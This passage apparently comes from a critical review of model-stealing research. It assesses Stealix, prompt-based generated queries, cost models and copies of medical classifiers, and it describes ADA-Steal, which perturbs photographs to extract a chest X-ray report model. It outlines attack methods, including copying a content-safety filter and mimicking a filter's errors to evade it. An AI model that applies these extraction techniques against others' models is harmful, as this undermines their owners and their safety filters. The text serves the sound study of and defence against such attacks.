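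5. In the mutation step, each image in the new triplet has a 60% chance of being swapped for a random one from the collections of seed, accepted and rejected images.
6. When the new generation has ten triplets, the attacker optimises and tests their prompts, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Each generation uses 100 queries, so the usual budget of 500 queries per class allows five generations, or about 50 prompts. The first generation does not use the victim's answers.

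It is debatable how much of this is really evolution. With one seed image per class, the seed never changes, so the algorithm can only vary the accepted and rejected images. At a 60% mutation rate, both survive in only 16% of new triplets, and in 36% the attacker replaces both at random. Stealix is therefore not very different from picking accepted and rejected images at random, and a test of that simpler procedure would have been useful.

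### A person with a dog

One of the paper's examples shows how rejected images help. In PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, an image's label names the largest object in it. The seed image for the "person" class also contained a prominent dog. OpenCLIP's scores don't indicate which of the two the attacker wants, and the first prompt contained "beagle" and "collie" as well as "hands". Stable Diffusion produced pictures of dogs. The victim assigned none of them to the person class, so the prompt consistency was 0.

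The attacker then used one of the dog pictures as the rejected image. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first prompt has a cosine of 0.30 with the seed image and 0.35 with the dog picture. The total loss is (1 − 0.30) + 0.35 = 1.05. A prompt about people might fit the seed slightly less well, with a cosine of 0.27, but have a cosine of only 0.10 with the dog picture. Its loss is 0.73 + 0.10 = 0.83, so the optimisation selects it. The actual second prompt kept "hands" and dropped the dog breeds, and the victim assigned all of the resulting images to the person class.

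The attacker did not need the word "person" for this. The same process picked out a dining table in a crowded scene. Given that scene, another method that learns only from the seed image generated people instead.

### How accurate are the copies?

Zhuang and colleagues tested Stealix on victim models trained on four datasets. One was a ten-class subset of DomainNet, which shows each class in six styles, such as sketches, clip art and photographs. The seed images for this dataset came from only one style, while the test covered all six.

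The comparison includes two more baselines, Real Guidance and DA-Fusion. Real Guidance uses the prompt "a photo of a" plus the class name. It starts from the seed image, but the setting used here replaces practically all of that image with noise. DA-Fusion learns a soft prompt from the seed image and doesn't convert it to words. It was designed to enlarge training sets, and was adapted for this comparison by having the victim label the generated images.

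The table gives the accuracy of the copies with hard labels and 500 queries per class, except for DFME, which had 2 million per class.

| Source of the queries | Seed images per class | Class names | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, for reference | – | – | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| Victim's own training data | – | – | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
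| Stealix | 1 | no | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| DA-Fusion | 1 | no | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Real Guidance | 1 | yes | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| Hondru and Ionescu | 0 | yes | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Knockoff Nets | 0 | no | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| DFME | 0 | no | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |

Stealix beats every rival attack on every dataset, by 7 to 22 percentage points. The victim's architecture doesn't matter much. On EuroSAT, copies of four different types of victim were between 65.9% and 73.4% accurate. The attacker's choice of architecture mattered more. MobileNet, a small network, reached only 51.9%, compared with 66% to 68% for three larger ones. An attacker can try several architectures on the same labelled images without making more queries.

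However, none of these copies could replace the original. The EuroSAT copy misclassifies about one image in three, while the victim misclassifies one in 55. That is too many errors for a company selling land-use maps. The CIFAR-10 copy is wrong half the time. Yet in a summary for general readers, Zhuang and colleagues write that attackers with no prompt knowledge "can effectively copy a model". A poor copy might still help someone craft adversarial examples, but these experiments did not measure that.

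In the row for the victim's own training data, an attacker with the same query budget as Stealix loses only 2.6 points of accuracy relative to the victim on EuroSAT. Stealix loses another 29.7, so almost all of its shortfall comes from the generated images rather than the small number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the query budget accounts for 17.1 points and the images for 27.1. More queries would help, but most of the gap would probably remain unless the generated images also became more like the real ones.

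PASCAL VOC looks like an exception, since Stealix there beats an attacker who has the victim's own data. The paper attributes this to the dataset having only about 73 training images per class, while Stealix can generate and label 500. But the victim model reached 82.7% after training on the same few images, because it started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The surrogates apparently did not. Anyone can download such a network, and a real attacker presumably would, so the experiments may understate the threat, perhaps by a lot.

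### Is the comparison fair to attackers who know the class names?

The paper claims that Stealix outperforms methods that use class names. That is true of the versions in the table, but Shi and colleagues did much better with class names. With the same budget, type of label and network architectures, their CIFAR-10 copy was 81.5% accurate, compared with 49.6% for Stealix.

Even without the training before the first query, their copy reached 47.9%. Real Guidance, which is nearly the same attack, reached only 27.4%. The 27.1% for Hondru and Ionescu's method is also surprisingly low, since they had reported a higher score with only four queries per class, though they used different networks and a different measure.

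I suspect the generator's settings explain part of this. All the diffusion-based attacks in the table used a guidance scale of 9, although Li and colleagues had got better results with weaker guidance toward the prompt. If strong guidance makes images from the same prompt more alike, it would hurt an attack with one prompt per class more than it hurts Stealix, which spreads its queries over dozens of prompts.

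Measurements of diversity fit this explanation. Zhuang and colleagues measured diversity with recall, which estimates how likely a random real image is to fall within the range the generated images cover. On CIFAR-10, recall was 0.76 for Stealix and 0.40 for Real Guidance, although the victim accepted similar shares of both sets of images. On PASCAL VOC, the scores were 0.30 and 0.07.

If the class names make good prompts, an attacker should use them. Stealix is more interesting for a victim like the EuroSAT classifier, where a name such as "pasture" doesn't indicate that the picture should be a satellite image.

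### How much does the victim's feedback help?

To test the contribution of feedback, Zhuang and colleagues ran a version that optimised prompts from the seed image alone, which reduces the method to PEZ. These are the accuracies with and without the feedback:

| | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed image only | 60.1% | 26.7% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Full Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

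Feedback helps on every dataset, but least on EuroSAT, where class names are the least useful and the seed image alone beats all the rival attacks. A satellite picture of a river shows little besides the river and its surroundings, so it may contain fewer misleading objects to remove than a photograph of a person with a dog. The test removes the accepted images, the rejected images and the selection of good triplets all at once, so it can't show whether the genetic algorithm itself helps.

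The researchers also checked whether prompt consistency is a sensible target by comparing it with the distance between generated and real images in the victim's own internal features. More consistent prompts gave closer images, with rank correlations from −0.63 to −0.88. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the victim computes its label directly from those features, so images that it assigns to a class will tend to have features typical of the class, whatever they look like to a person.

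A second, more convincing check compared two prompts for each dataset, one with fairly low consistency and one with the highest. Each prompt was used to generate 500 images, and surrogates were trained on equal numbers of accepted images. The more consistent prompt gave the better copy on all four datasets. Still, high consistency is not enough for a good copy. On CIFAR-10, Stealix reached nearly 100% consistency, but its copy was wrong on half of the test images.

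### Could a person write a better prompt?

Zhuang and colleagues used InstructBLIP, a vision-language model that can write text about an image, as a stand-in for a human attacker. They gave it the EuroSAT seed images and class names and asked for prompts that would produce similar pictures. It wrote sensible prompts that mentioned aerial and satellite views. The copied models were 55.2% accurate, compared with 65.9% for Stealix. Average prompt consistency was 41.0%, compared with 73.7% for Stealix, though these two figures are not quite comparable because Stealix's is the best value it reached at any budget.

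The largest reported failure was for the residential class. InstructBLIP generated the prompt "an aerial view of a residential area", which anyone might have written, but the victim model classified only 8.8% of the resulting images as residential. Stealix reached 71.0% for this class. EuroSAT images are blurry and only 64 pixels wide, and I suspect the prompt instead produced sharp pictures of houses seen from a low-flying plane.

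This shows that a sensible description can be a bad prompt, but InstructBLIP is a weak substitute for a determined person. It wrote one prompt per class without any feedback from the victim, while Stealix had about 50 attempts per class with feedback after each generation. A human attacker who saw the victim reject nine out of ten pictures would look at the seed image again and try "blurry, low resolution, seen from space". A fairer test would give a vision-language model as many attempts as Stealix and show it the accepted and rejected images. These models have also improved a lot since InstructBLIP came out in 2023, so the 10.7-point gap may no longer exist.

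Stealix's main advantage over a person is probably that it is automatic. Someone could rewrite prompts by hand for ten classes in an afternoon, but doing so for a thousand classes would be very tedious.

### An image-safety classifier

In the experiments described so far, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. They also attacked a classifier that other people had trained on private data. It labels images as safe or not safe for work, and was among the four most downloaded image classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone can download it, so nobody needs to steal it, but it is a reasonable stand-in for a commercial content filter.

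The test set had 200 images, half of them safe. The victim model classified 92.0% of them correctly. With one seed image and 500 queries for each of the two classes, Stealix produced a copy with 73.0% accuracy. DA-Fusion reached 62.3%. Real Guidance got 50.0%, the same as guessing, because its prompts did not produce any unsafe images.

Zhuang and colleagues describe the 73.0% as "effectively replicating the victim model", which is too generous. A coin toss would get 50%, so the victim is 42 points better than chance and the copy only 23. With only 200 test images, the copy's score also has a margin of error of about six points either way. A filter that misclassifies more than a quarter of images would be of little use to a website. The failure of Real Guidance is perhaps more instructive. One example image was much more useful to the attacker than the class name "not safe for work", which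 covers many kinds of image without describing any of them.

### What the seed images give away

Stealix needs only one image per class, but a real attacker might struggle to find one for every class. Pictures of rivers or dogs are easy to find. If the class is "defect type 7", though, the attacker needs a picture that the victim model actually puts in that class, and can only find one by sending the model pictures of faulty parts until it returns that label. The query budget in the experiments counts only generated images, so it leaves out this search. A competitor in the same industry may already have many suitable pictures, but someone outside it may have none, and then Stealix can't start.

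The seed images also came from the same datasets as the victims' training images, so they had the right resolution, viewpoint and amount of blur, the details that InstructBLIP's prompts seem to have missed. A competitor's own photographs might come from a different satellite or camera. DomainNet partly tests the effect of such a difference, because the seeds there came from only one of six styles, and Stealix still did better than rival methods. But those seeds still came from the same collection as the victim's data.

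The quality of the copies depends on the victim's labels as well as the seeds. When the same team trained surrogates on DA-Fusion's images without querying the victim for labels, the copies were much worse.

The seed image is also somewhat at odds with the assumption that the attacker can't describe the data. Anyone who holds a satellite photograph of a river can see that it shows a river, so withholding the word "river" imposes a handicap that a real attacker wouldn't face. The assumption makes more sense for an automated attack on many classifiers, or for classes that only a specialist could name. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), the dissertation that includes this work, describes the method as robust even in specialised settings where the meanings of the classes are vague or unavailable. Results on the four main datasets can't establish this, because those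 datasets consist of ordinary things whose names the researchers chose to hide. Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP were presumably trained on many pictures of dogs and rivers. Their training data may have included very few examples of a class such as "defect type 7", and in that case no prompt, however well optimised, would make the generator draw it. The team's tests on two medical classifiers come closer to this situation, and Stealix had a much smaller advantage there.

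## How much of the copy's accuracy comes from the copied model?

A surrogate trained on generated images gets some of its accuracy from the image generator and some from the victim model. The victim labels the images, but an attacker who asks Stable Diffusion for a dog usually gets a picture of a dog, and so has a usable label before querying the victim. Papers on these attacks mostly report the accuracy of the finished copy, which includes whatever accuracy the attacker could have reached without the victim. The victim's contribution is the difference between the two.

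### A copy that makes no queries

Shi and colleagues published the figures needed for this subtraction. They first trained their surrogate on 200,000 generated images, with labels taken from the prompts, and measured its accuracy before the first query.

| Answers from the victim | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 45.5% |
| Hard labels | 81.5% (5,000 queries) | 60.5% (150,000 queries) |
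| Soft labels | 88.8% (5,000 queries) | 72.3% (150,000 queries) |
| Victim, for reference | 93.9% | 79.9% |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 hard labels added about one point, which could be variation between runs. Even 200,000 hard labels added only about 7 points, bringing the copy to 87.9%. That budget equals the number of generated images, so the attacker presumably sent all of them. If so, the 7 points are a fairly clean measure of how much better the victim's labels were than the prompts, although the extra training may also have contributed. The gain cut errors by more than a third, from 19.4% of test images to 12.1%.

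The victim contributed more on CIFAR-100, where its hard labels added 15 points to the surrogate's accuracy. Class names are less reliable prompts for this dataset. For example, the class "ray" is a fish, but a generator prompted with "ray" may draw a sunbeam. The victim's label can correct this error before the surrogate trains on the image.

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 soft labels improved the copy slightly more than 200,000 hard labels did. So the victim's soft labels contained useful information that the surrogate hadn't learned from prompt labels, but the top class alone conveyed little of it.

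With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, none of the rival attacks got above 14%. A surrogate that never queried the victim would have beaten them by almost as much as the full attack did, so the comparison mainly shows that Stable Diffusion is a good source of labelled pictures.

When Shi and colleagues skipped the training on prompt labels and used only 5,000 queries to the victim, the copy reached 47.9% accuracy. The generator had drawn those 5,000 images class by class, so each image already had a label from its prompt. Without a surrogate trained on the same images and their prompt labels, we can't tell whether the victim's answers were any better than those labels.

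### The same images with different labels

Zhuang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in an appendix to the Stealix paper. They trained surrogates twice on the images generated by DA-Fusion, which learns a soft prompt from one seed image. In one run, each image kept the class of its seed, as in ordinary data augmentation. In the other, the victim labelled the images, at 500 queries per class.

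| Labels on DA-Fusion's images | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the seed image | 29.9% | 10.7% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Victim's answers | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |

The victim's answers helped on every dataset and nearly doubled the copy's accuracy on EuroSAT. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that querying the victim is essential even when the attacker has an image of every class.

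Image quality can explain both this result and the apparently opposite CIFAR-10 result above. DA-Fusion often produced poor images from EuroSAT's blurred seed images, sometimes just random blocks of colour. Labelling such an image "river" is useless or harmful, but the victim's output still shows how the victim classifies it. When a prompt reliably produces images of the right class, the victim's output mostly matches the label the attacker already assumed.

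The test shows that the victim's labels were valuable for these particular images, but it doesn't measure how well an attacker could do without a victim, because such an attacker would be unlikely to choose DA-Fusion. On CIFAR-10, the augmented copy reached 18.9% accuracy, while using prompt labels gave 80.6% in the other paper.

Neither team reports a further baseline, which is how accurately a CLIP-type model classifies the same images without further training. Stealix already uses such a model, OpenCLIP, to score how well prompts fit images. To classify an image with it, the attacker would write a short description of each class and pick the one that fits the image best. Large models of this type do very well on everyday photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and less well on satellite images. On CIFAR-10, OpenCLIP alone would almost certainly beat the 49.6% that Stealix achieved.

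This comparison is slightly unfair because the attacker in Stealix doesn't know the class names. But that attacker has a seed image for each class, and could use OpenCLIP to assign each new image to the class with the most similar seed. This might work poorly with only one picture per class, particularly if the "person" picture also contains a dog. Still, it requires no queries and uses only what the attacker already has, so its accuracy is the natural baseline for Stealix.

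### Is there anything left to steal?

A sceptic could argue more generally from these results that open generators make extraction easier mainly where it is least worth doing. Open models can supply good queries only for tasks where they can draw and name the images well, and for those tasks an attacker has little reason to copy somebody else's classifier.

The second step is not justified, because a generator can produce useful queries for a task without being able to answer them. Li and colleagues generated pictures of the ImageNet classes and used them to train a student for CIFAR-100. The student reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for its teacher, the larger classifier that labelled the pictures. Their flower classifier is a stronger example because the prompts named none of its classes, so the student must have learned which flower was which from the teacher's answers. However,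 these students were trained on the probability of every class, and a service that returns only hard labels would have revealed much less.

The victim model contributes most to the copy's accuracy when the generator can produce roughly the right kind of image but the attacker can't label it. This may be true of classifiers for flower species or land use, but it isn't true of classifiers for dogs and trucks.

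### Does extraction save the attacker anything?

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, made the sceptical case in terms of cost, without considering pretrained image generators. They argue that stealing a model for its accuracy succeeds only if it costs less than building one. Leaving aside the cost of training, they write the cost for either party as:

cost = n × (price per label + price of collecting one image)

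For CIFAR-10, they treat collecting the images as practically free and estimate that labelling all 60,000 would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. DFME, the attack that trains a generator from scratch, needs 20 million queries, so it costs less than $2,400 only if each query costs under $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per query for the same total. The $0.80 figure assumes that 3,000 images are enough, which is doubtful, because in their experiments a copy trained with 10% of the victim's training data reached only 79.2% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5%. With half of the data, the copy reached 92.1%.

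The main finding is that suitable images matter more than clever query selection. An attacker with 1% of the training data gained a lot by adding images from elsewhere, but one with 50% gained at most 1.4 points. Shafran and colleagues also altered the victim model to give plausible but wrong answers whenever its confidence in an image was low. This removed most of the benefit of unrelated images and sometimes left the attacker worse off than with a few real images alone.

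They then tested how much the victim's answers help an attacker who has suitable images. They trained copies on part of the victim's training set with soft labels, hard labels or the true labels. All three gave nearly the same accuracy, and the copies improved at about the same rate during training. They conclude that the victim is merely a "labeling oracle", and that the attacker might buy labels more cheaply elsewhere.

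This experiment probably understates how much a victim can reveal. The attacker used images from the victim's own training data, and a classifier usually labels nearly all of those correctly, with high confidence. Hard labels, soft labels and true labels are therefore almost the same for these images, even though the victim's outputs might reveal more about new ones. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that every paper comparing probabilities with labels got better copies from probabilities. The results in Shafran and colleagues' appendix are also more mixed than their conclusion. For an attacker with 1% of the training data and a supply of random noise images, soft labels raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2%. With 10% of the data, the gain was about one percentage point.

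The victim could easily be the cheapest labeller available. At the $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2016, labelling 60,000 images through the victim would cost $30, not $2,400, though that price is old and many services charge more. Shafran and colleagues accept that the victim may be the cheapest option in fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive.

Open generators both weaken and strengthen the argument made by Shafran and colleagues. The main obstacle they identified was getting suitable images, and open generators provide nearly suitable ones for very little money. But the prompts also serve as free labels, so querying the victim is useful only if its labels are better than the prompts. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, they were better by at most 7 points.

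### Copying the victim's mistakes

All of this assumes that the attacker wants an accurate classifier, but some attackers want to predict how a particular victim model will behave. *ML-Doctor* (2021) points out that many attacks, such as those using adversarial examples, require access to a model's internals, and that a stolen copy can help an attacker carry them out. These attackers value the victim's peculiar decisions, which an open model can't contain. Querying the victim might raise a copy's accuracy by only one point and still make the copy much more like the victim. Shafran and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of extraction from their study.

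The right measure for such an attacker is agreement, which has two parts:

agreement = (share of images both get right) + (share both get wrong with the same answer)

The copy's accuracy is weak evidence of how much it learned from the victim. The victim is 93.9% accurate, so the copy made without queries could agree with it on 74.5% to 86.7% of images, depending on how many of their errors coincide. For the copy made with 200,000 queries, the range is 81.8% to 93.9%. Because the ranges overlap, it is possible, though unlikely, that the queries made the copy no more like the victim. Shi and colleagues write that the copy's outputs closely match the victim's, but they give no agreement figures.

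In the paper's CIFAR-10 results, as the budget rose from 10,000 to 200,000 queries, the copy's accuracy rose by less than 4 points, while the share of adversarial images made with the copy that fooled the victim rose from 68.8% to 99.3%. This is what one would expect if queries taught the copy about the victim's peculiarities. However, the paper elsewhere gives a success rate of 70.8% for 150,000 hard labels and 98.7% for 150,000 soft labels. The 99.3% is much closer to the soft-label result, so the increase may come from a change in the type of label.

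Even an agreement score can mislead, because two good classifiers will agree on most images simply by being right. Oliynyk and colleagues also measured *joint accuracy*, the share of images that both models get right. Subtracting it from agreement gives the share of images on which both models make the same mistake. The researchers trained 180 surrogates against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using hard labels and up to 45,000 queries, with Stable Diffusion as one of three image sources. The surrogates reproduced the victim's correct answers significantly better than its errors, and they could reach higher agreement with more accurate victims.

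This weakens the reply to the sceptic, because the victim's errors are what an open model can't supply. A plausible explanation for the result is that correct answers follow patterns that almost any pictures of a class will show, while many errors depend on accidents of the victim's training that a few thousand queries may never reveal. But reproducing even a small share of a malware filter's errors could be enough for someone who needs only one way past it.

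A direct test would be to train three surrogates on the same generated images with the same settings. The first would use prompt labels, the second the victim's answers, and the third the answers of an unrelated classifier of equal accuracy. The test would then compare how often each surrogate repeats the victim's mistakes on test images. If the second surrogate repeated 40% of them and the other two 25%, the 15-point difference would be due to information specific to this victim. The third surrogate is necessary because unrelated classifiers often make the same mistake on a difficult image.

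### Why the published figures can't be ranked

Results from different papers can't be compared directly to see which attack takes the most from its victim. For example, using class-name prompting on CIFAR-10, Zhuang and colleagues got 27.4% and Shi and colleagues got 81.5%, although both used "a photo of a" plus the class name, 5,000 queries, hard labels, a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 surrogate.

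| | Zhuang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images used in training | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Source of labels | Victim | Prompts, then victim for 5,000 images |
| Denoising steps per image | 25 | 50 |
| Strength of the push toward the prompt | 9 | Default setting |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of the copy | 27.4% | 81.5% |

Zhuang and colleagues trained their surrogate for 50 passes over 5,000 images, or 250,000 presentations. A single pass of the other surrogate's training covered nearly 250,000 different images, almost 50 times as many as Zhuang and colleagues used.

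The number of images can't be the whole explanation, though, because the copy that reached 47.9% also used only 5,000. Zhuang and colleagues also re-ran the attack by Hondru and Ionescu, which generates 50,000 images and guesses labels for those it doesn't send to the victim. That copy scored 27.1%, no better than plain prompting. A weak surrogate may have guessed many of the labels wrongly, but one would still expect the extra images to help somewhat if only their number mattered.

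The generated images are a likelier cause of the poor result than the learning rate and other training settings. Zhuang and colleagues deliberately reused the victim's settings without tuning them, but their procedure worked reasonably well on real photographs. With 5,000 of the victim's own training images, it produced a copy with 76.7% accuracy, close to the 79.2% that Shafran and colleagues got from the same number of images with the advantage of soft labels. If the training procedure were the main problem, the copy trained on real photographs should have been poor too. The generated images' low diversity score also fits this explanation.

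Results with soft labels are no easier to compare. On CIFAR-100, the student that Li and colleagues trained on 50,000 images came within 1.5 points of its teacher's accuracy, while the copy that Shi and colleagues made with 150,000 queries stayed 7.6 points behind its victim. But Li and colleagues trained for 240 passes, and distillation usually involves running the teacher again on a newly cropped or flipped version of each image in every pass. If they did so, the student learned from about 12 million answers, all of which an attacker would have to pay for.

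## Do these attacks work on specialised models?

Zhuang and colleagues designed Stealix partly for specialised fields, "where high-value models are the most common". Their main experiments used everyday photographs and satellite images, but an appendix describes attacks on two medical classifiers. These attacks test what happens when Stable Diffusion can barely draw the subject, whereas it can draw a dog or a river.

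### Tumour slides and retinas

The first victim model classified tissue as benign or tumour from small patches of microscope slides in the PatchCamelyon dataset (PCAM). The second graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina in the RetinaMNIST dataset. As before, the attacker received hard labels and could make 500 queries per class, except that DFME had 2 million.

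| Source of the queries | PCAM | RetinaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, for reference | 91.2% | 61.7% |
| Victim's own training data | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |
| DA-Fusion | 61.5% | 56.7% |
| Real Guidance | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Hondru and Ionescu | 60.1% | 55.3% |
| Knockoff Nets | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| DFME | 50.0% | 46.1% |

Random guessing would score 50% on PCAM, so the victim is 41 points better than chance and the Stealix copy only 12. With real tissue images and the same 1,000 queries, an attacker's copy reached 76.3%. The query limit therefore accounts for about 15 points of Stealix's shortfall, and the use of generated images for about another 14.

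The retina results seem to be a weak test of these attacks, although the scores look much better. Stealix came within four points of the victim, but Knockoff Nets came within six by sending CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. DFME got 46.1% with images that look like noise, whereas guessing evenly among the five grades would give 20%. Presumably one grade is much more common than the others, so a copy can score well just by favouring it. The victim is also wrong on 38% of images, which narrows the gap between a good copy's score and a bad one's.

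Stable Diffusion struggled to produce images that looked like retinas, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to a shortage of medical images in its training data. Stealix's lead over the next-best attack, 7 to 22 points on the four main datasets, shrank to 1.3 points on retinas and 0.4 on PCAM. The medical figures are averages of three runs without margins of error, so leads this small could easily be due to chance.

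The victim's feedback may also be less useful here. A PCAM classifier labels every image "benign" or "tumour", even if the image doesn't show tissue. If it classifies pink wallpaper as a tumour, a prompt for pink wallpaper gets a perfect prompt consistency score, and the score doesn't steer Stealix towards a prompt that produces tissue.

Even so, all four attacks that used Stable Diffusion beat Knockoff Nets on PCAM by at least ten points. CIFAR-10 is a narrow set of photographs, though, and a better choice of public images might have done as well. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that includes some experiments, tried a somewhat broader pool against a different tissue classifier, which was 85.7% accurate. The queries were everyday photographs and medical images of another kind. The copies reached between 35% and 40%. (The survey gives two different figures for soft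 labels.)

### Public scans instead of generated ones

Thesia and Suthar argue that attackers need generated images in fields such as medicine and industry because no similar public data exist there, but such data do exist for some kinds of scan. Their experiments included no medical images, and the closest they came to industry was traffic signs.

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They took their queries from 64 public ultrasound videos containing 15,800 frames, and ignored the diagnoses supplied with them. The victim returned hard labels for 5,000 frames. The researchers trained a model on those labels, then used it to label the remaining frames, keeping only labels predicted with more than 95% confidence. This step resembles Hondru and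 Ionescu's use of leftover generated images. The final surrogate was trained on both sets of frames.

| | Accuracy | Cancers detected | Healthy or benign cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90.2% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Most accurate copy | 77.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Radiologist A | 70.0% | 70.7% | 87.3% |
| Radiologist B | 68.3% | 73.2% | 81.1% |

The copy detects almost as many cancers as the victim model but raises more than twice as many false alarms. Raj and colleagues emphasise that the copy is more accurate than either radiologist, but both radiologists raised fewer false alarms. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 122 images, which would give the copy's accuracy a margin of error of more than seven percentage points either way.

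This is a better copy than anything Stealix made of the tissue classifier, but the tests differ in more than the source of the images. Raj and colleagues made five times as many queries and, apparently unlike the Stealix experiments, started their surrogates from networks already trained on ImageNet. Still, an attacker who can find public scans of the right type should probably send those before trying a general image generator.

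### A model that writes X-ray reports

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to use ordinary photographs to copy CheXagent, a model that takes a chest X-ray and writes the findings section of a radiology report. Each query returns a whole paragraph, rather than the single label a classifier would return. The attacker sees only this text, and has no X-rays or medical training.

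CheXagent writes a report about any picture it receives, including a photograph of a mushroom. These reports are short and repetitive and rarely mention a disease, so a surrogate trained on them learns little about illness. The attack, called ADA-Steal, tries to get more varied reports as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim 500 photographs from CIFAR-100 and trains a surrogate on the photographs and the victim's reports.
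2. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight language model, writes example descriptions of normal and abnormal chest X-rays. It sees no images. The attacker assembles these into invented reports, with abnormal descriptions making up 80% of the parts.
3. The attacker alters each photograph slightly so that the surrogate becomes more likely to produce the invented report.
4. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the victim, trains the surrogate on the reports that come back, and repeats the process until the budget of 1,500 queries runs out.

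The alteration in step 3 uses a standard method for making adversarial examples:

change to x = −ε × sign( gradient of L( S(x), r ) )

Here x is the photograph, r is the invented report, and L is the surrogate S's loss on that report, which is small when S assigns the report a high probability. The attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that lowers the loss. DFME had to estimate such gradients by querying the victim, whereas ADA-Steal computes them exactly from the surrogate. The attacker hopes that the victim will respond to the altered photograph in a similar way, and sometimes it does. For example, CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes when given the altered mushroom photograph.

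The published formula lacks a minus sign, probably because of a slip in the notation. As written, it would make the invented report less likely instead of more. Shen and colleagues do not report a test with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much the direction of the change matters. They do show that the attack works less well without the language model's descriptions.

This attack depends on open-weight models because the attacker needs the surrogate's weights to compute the gradient. None of these models generates images. In the main test, the surrogate started as IDEFICS, a general vision-language model with 9 billion parameters. Zephyr is easier to replace, and the attack worked better when GPT-4, a hosted model, was used instead.

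### Did the copy learn to read X-rays?

Shen and colleagues compared the surrogate's reports with those of radiologists on two sets of real chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two reports share in the same order. The RadGraph score compares the medical findings extracted from each report and how they relate to one another. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Because the surrogate's reports are compared with the radiologists' and not the victim's, the scores are closer to measuring accuracy than agreement with the victim.

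| | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, IU X-Ray | RadGraph, IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 26.5 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 14.6 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| Unaltered photographs | 20.2 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 14.0 |
| ADA-Steal | 23.2 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 19.4 |

The copy reached about three quarters of the victim's RadGraph score, although its makers had not seen an X-ray. A second surrogate scored 25.8 on IU X-Ray, practically equal to the victim. But that surrogate was CheXagent with its language component reset to an ordinary open model. It presumably kept the image-reading component, which CheXagent's developers had trained on X-rays, so this attacker did benefit from medical data.

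These scores don't establish that the copy can recognise disease. Many chest X-rays show nothing abnormal, and radiologists describe them in stock phrases about clear lungs and a normal heart. A model that wrote the same normal report for every patient might score fairly well, and the paper doesn't include this baseline. The surrogate trained on unaltered photographs learned mostly from bland, repetitive reports but still got 60% of the victim's RadGraph score on MIMIC-CXR.

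A test with real X-rays adds to the doubt. Shen and colleagues expected the attack to work best when the attacker started from MIMIC-CXR images. With ε at 0.05, that attacker scored 7.9 on the RadGraph measure for MIMIC-CXR, while one who started from everyday photographs scored 14.1. The researchers suggest that the alterations spoiled the X-rays. Alternatively, real X-rays may produce reports full of specific diseases, which a poorly trained surrogate then attributes to the wrong patients. A surrogate trained on bland reports would make fewer such errors. An attack with unaltered X-rays would help to separate these explanations.

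ROUGE-L is a particularly poor guide to medical skill. When the researchers attacked Med-Flamingo, a different medical model, IDEFICS had a higher ROUGE-L score than the victim before the attack began. They also left out CheXbert, a program that identifies which conditions a report mentions, because they considered it unreliable on these reports, so there is no figure for how often the copy detects an enlarged heart when the patient has one. ADA-Steal clearly transfers the form and much of the usual content of a radiology report, but this evidence does not fully support Shen and colleagues' claim that it steals the model's function.

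### Victims built on public models

The owner of a specialised model often has few labelled images, so they have good reason to start from a large network that someone else has already trained. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, found that this can make the finished model easier to copy. They sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to classifiers built on various public networks and received hard labels. Their surrogate was built on ViT-L/16, a large *vision transformer* (a newer type of image network). The surrogate and the victim agreed on 94.3% of CIFAR-10 test images when the victim was also built on ViT-L/16, and on 73.2% when it was built on ResNet-18, a small conventional network. The figures were 60.5% and 40.2% for a dataset of indoor scenes, and 62.9% and 46.2% for a dataset of 256 kinds of object.

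The proposed cause is that victim and surrogate share features. In these tests, the owner trained only the last layer of the network, so the victim has the form:

class scores = W × f(x) + b

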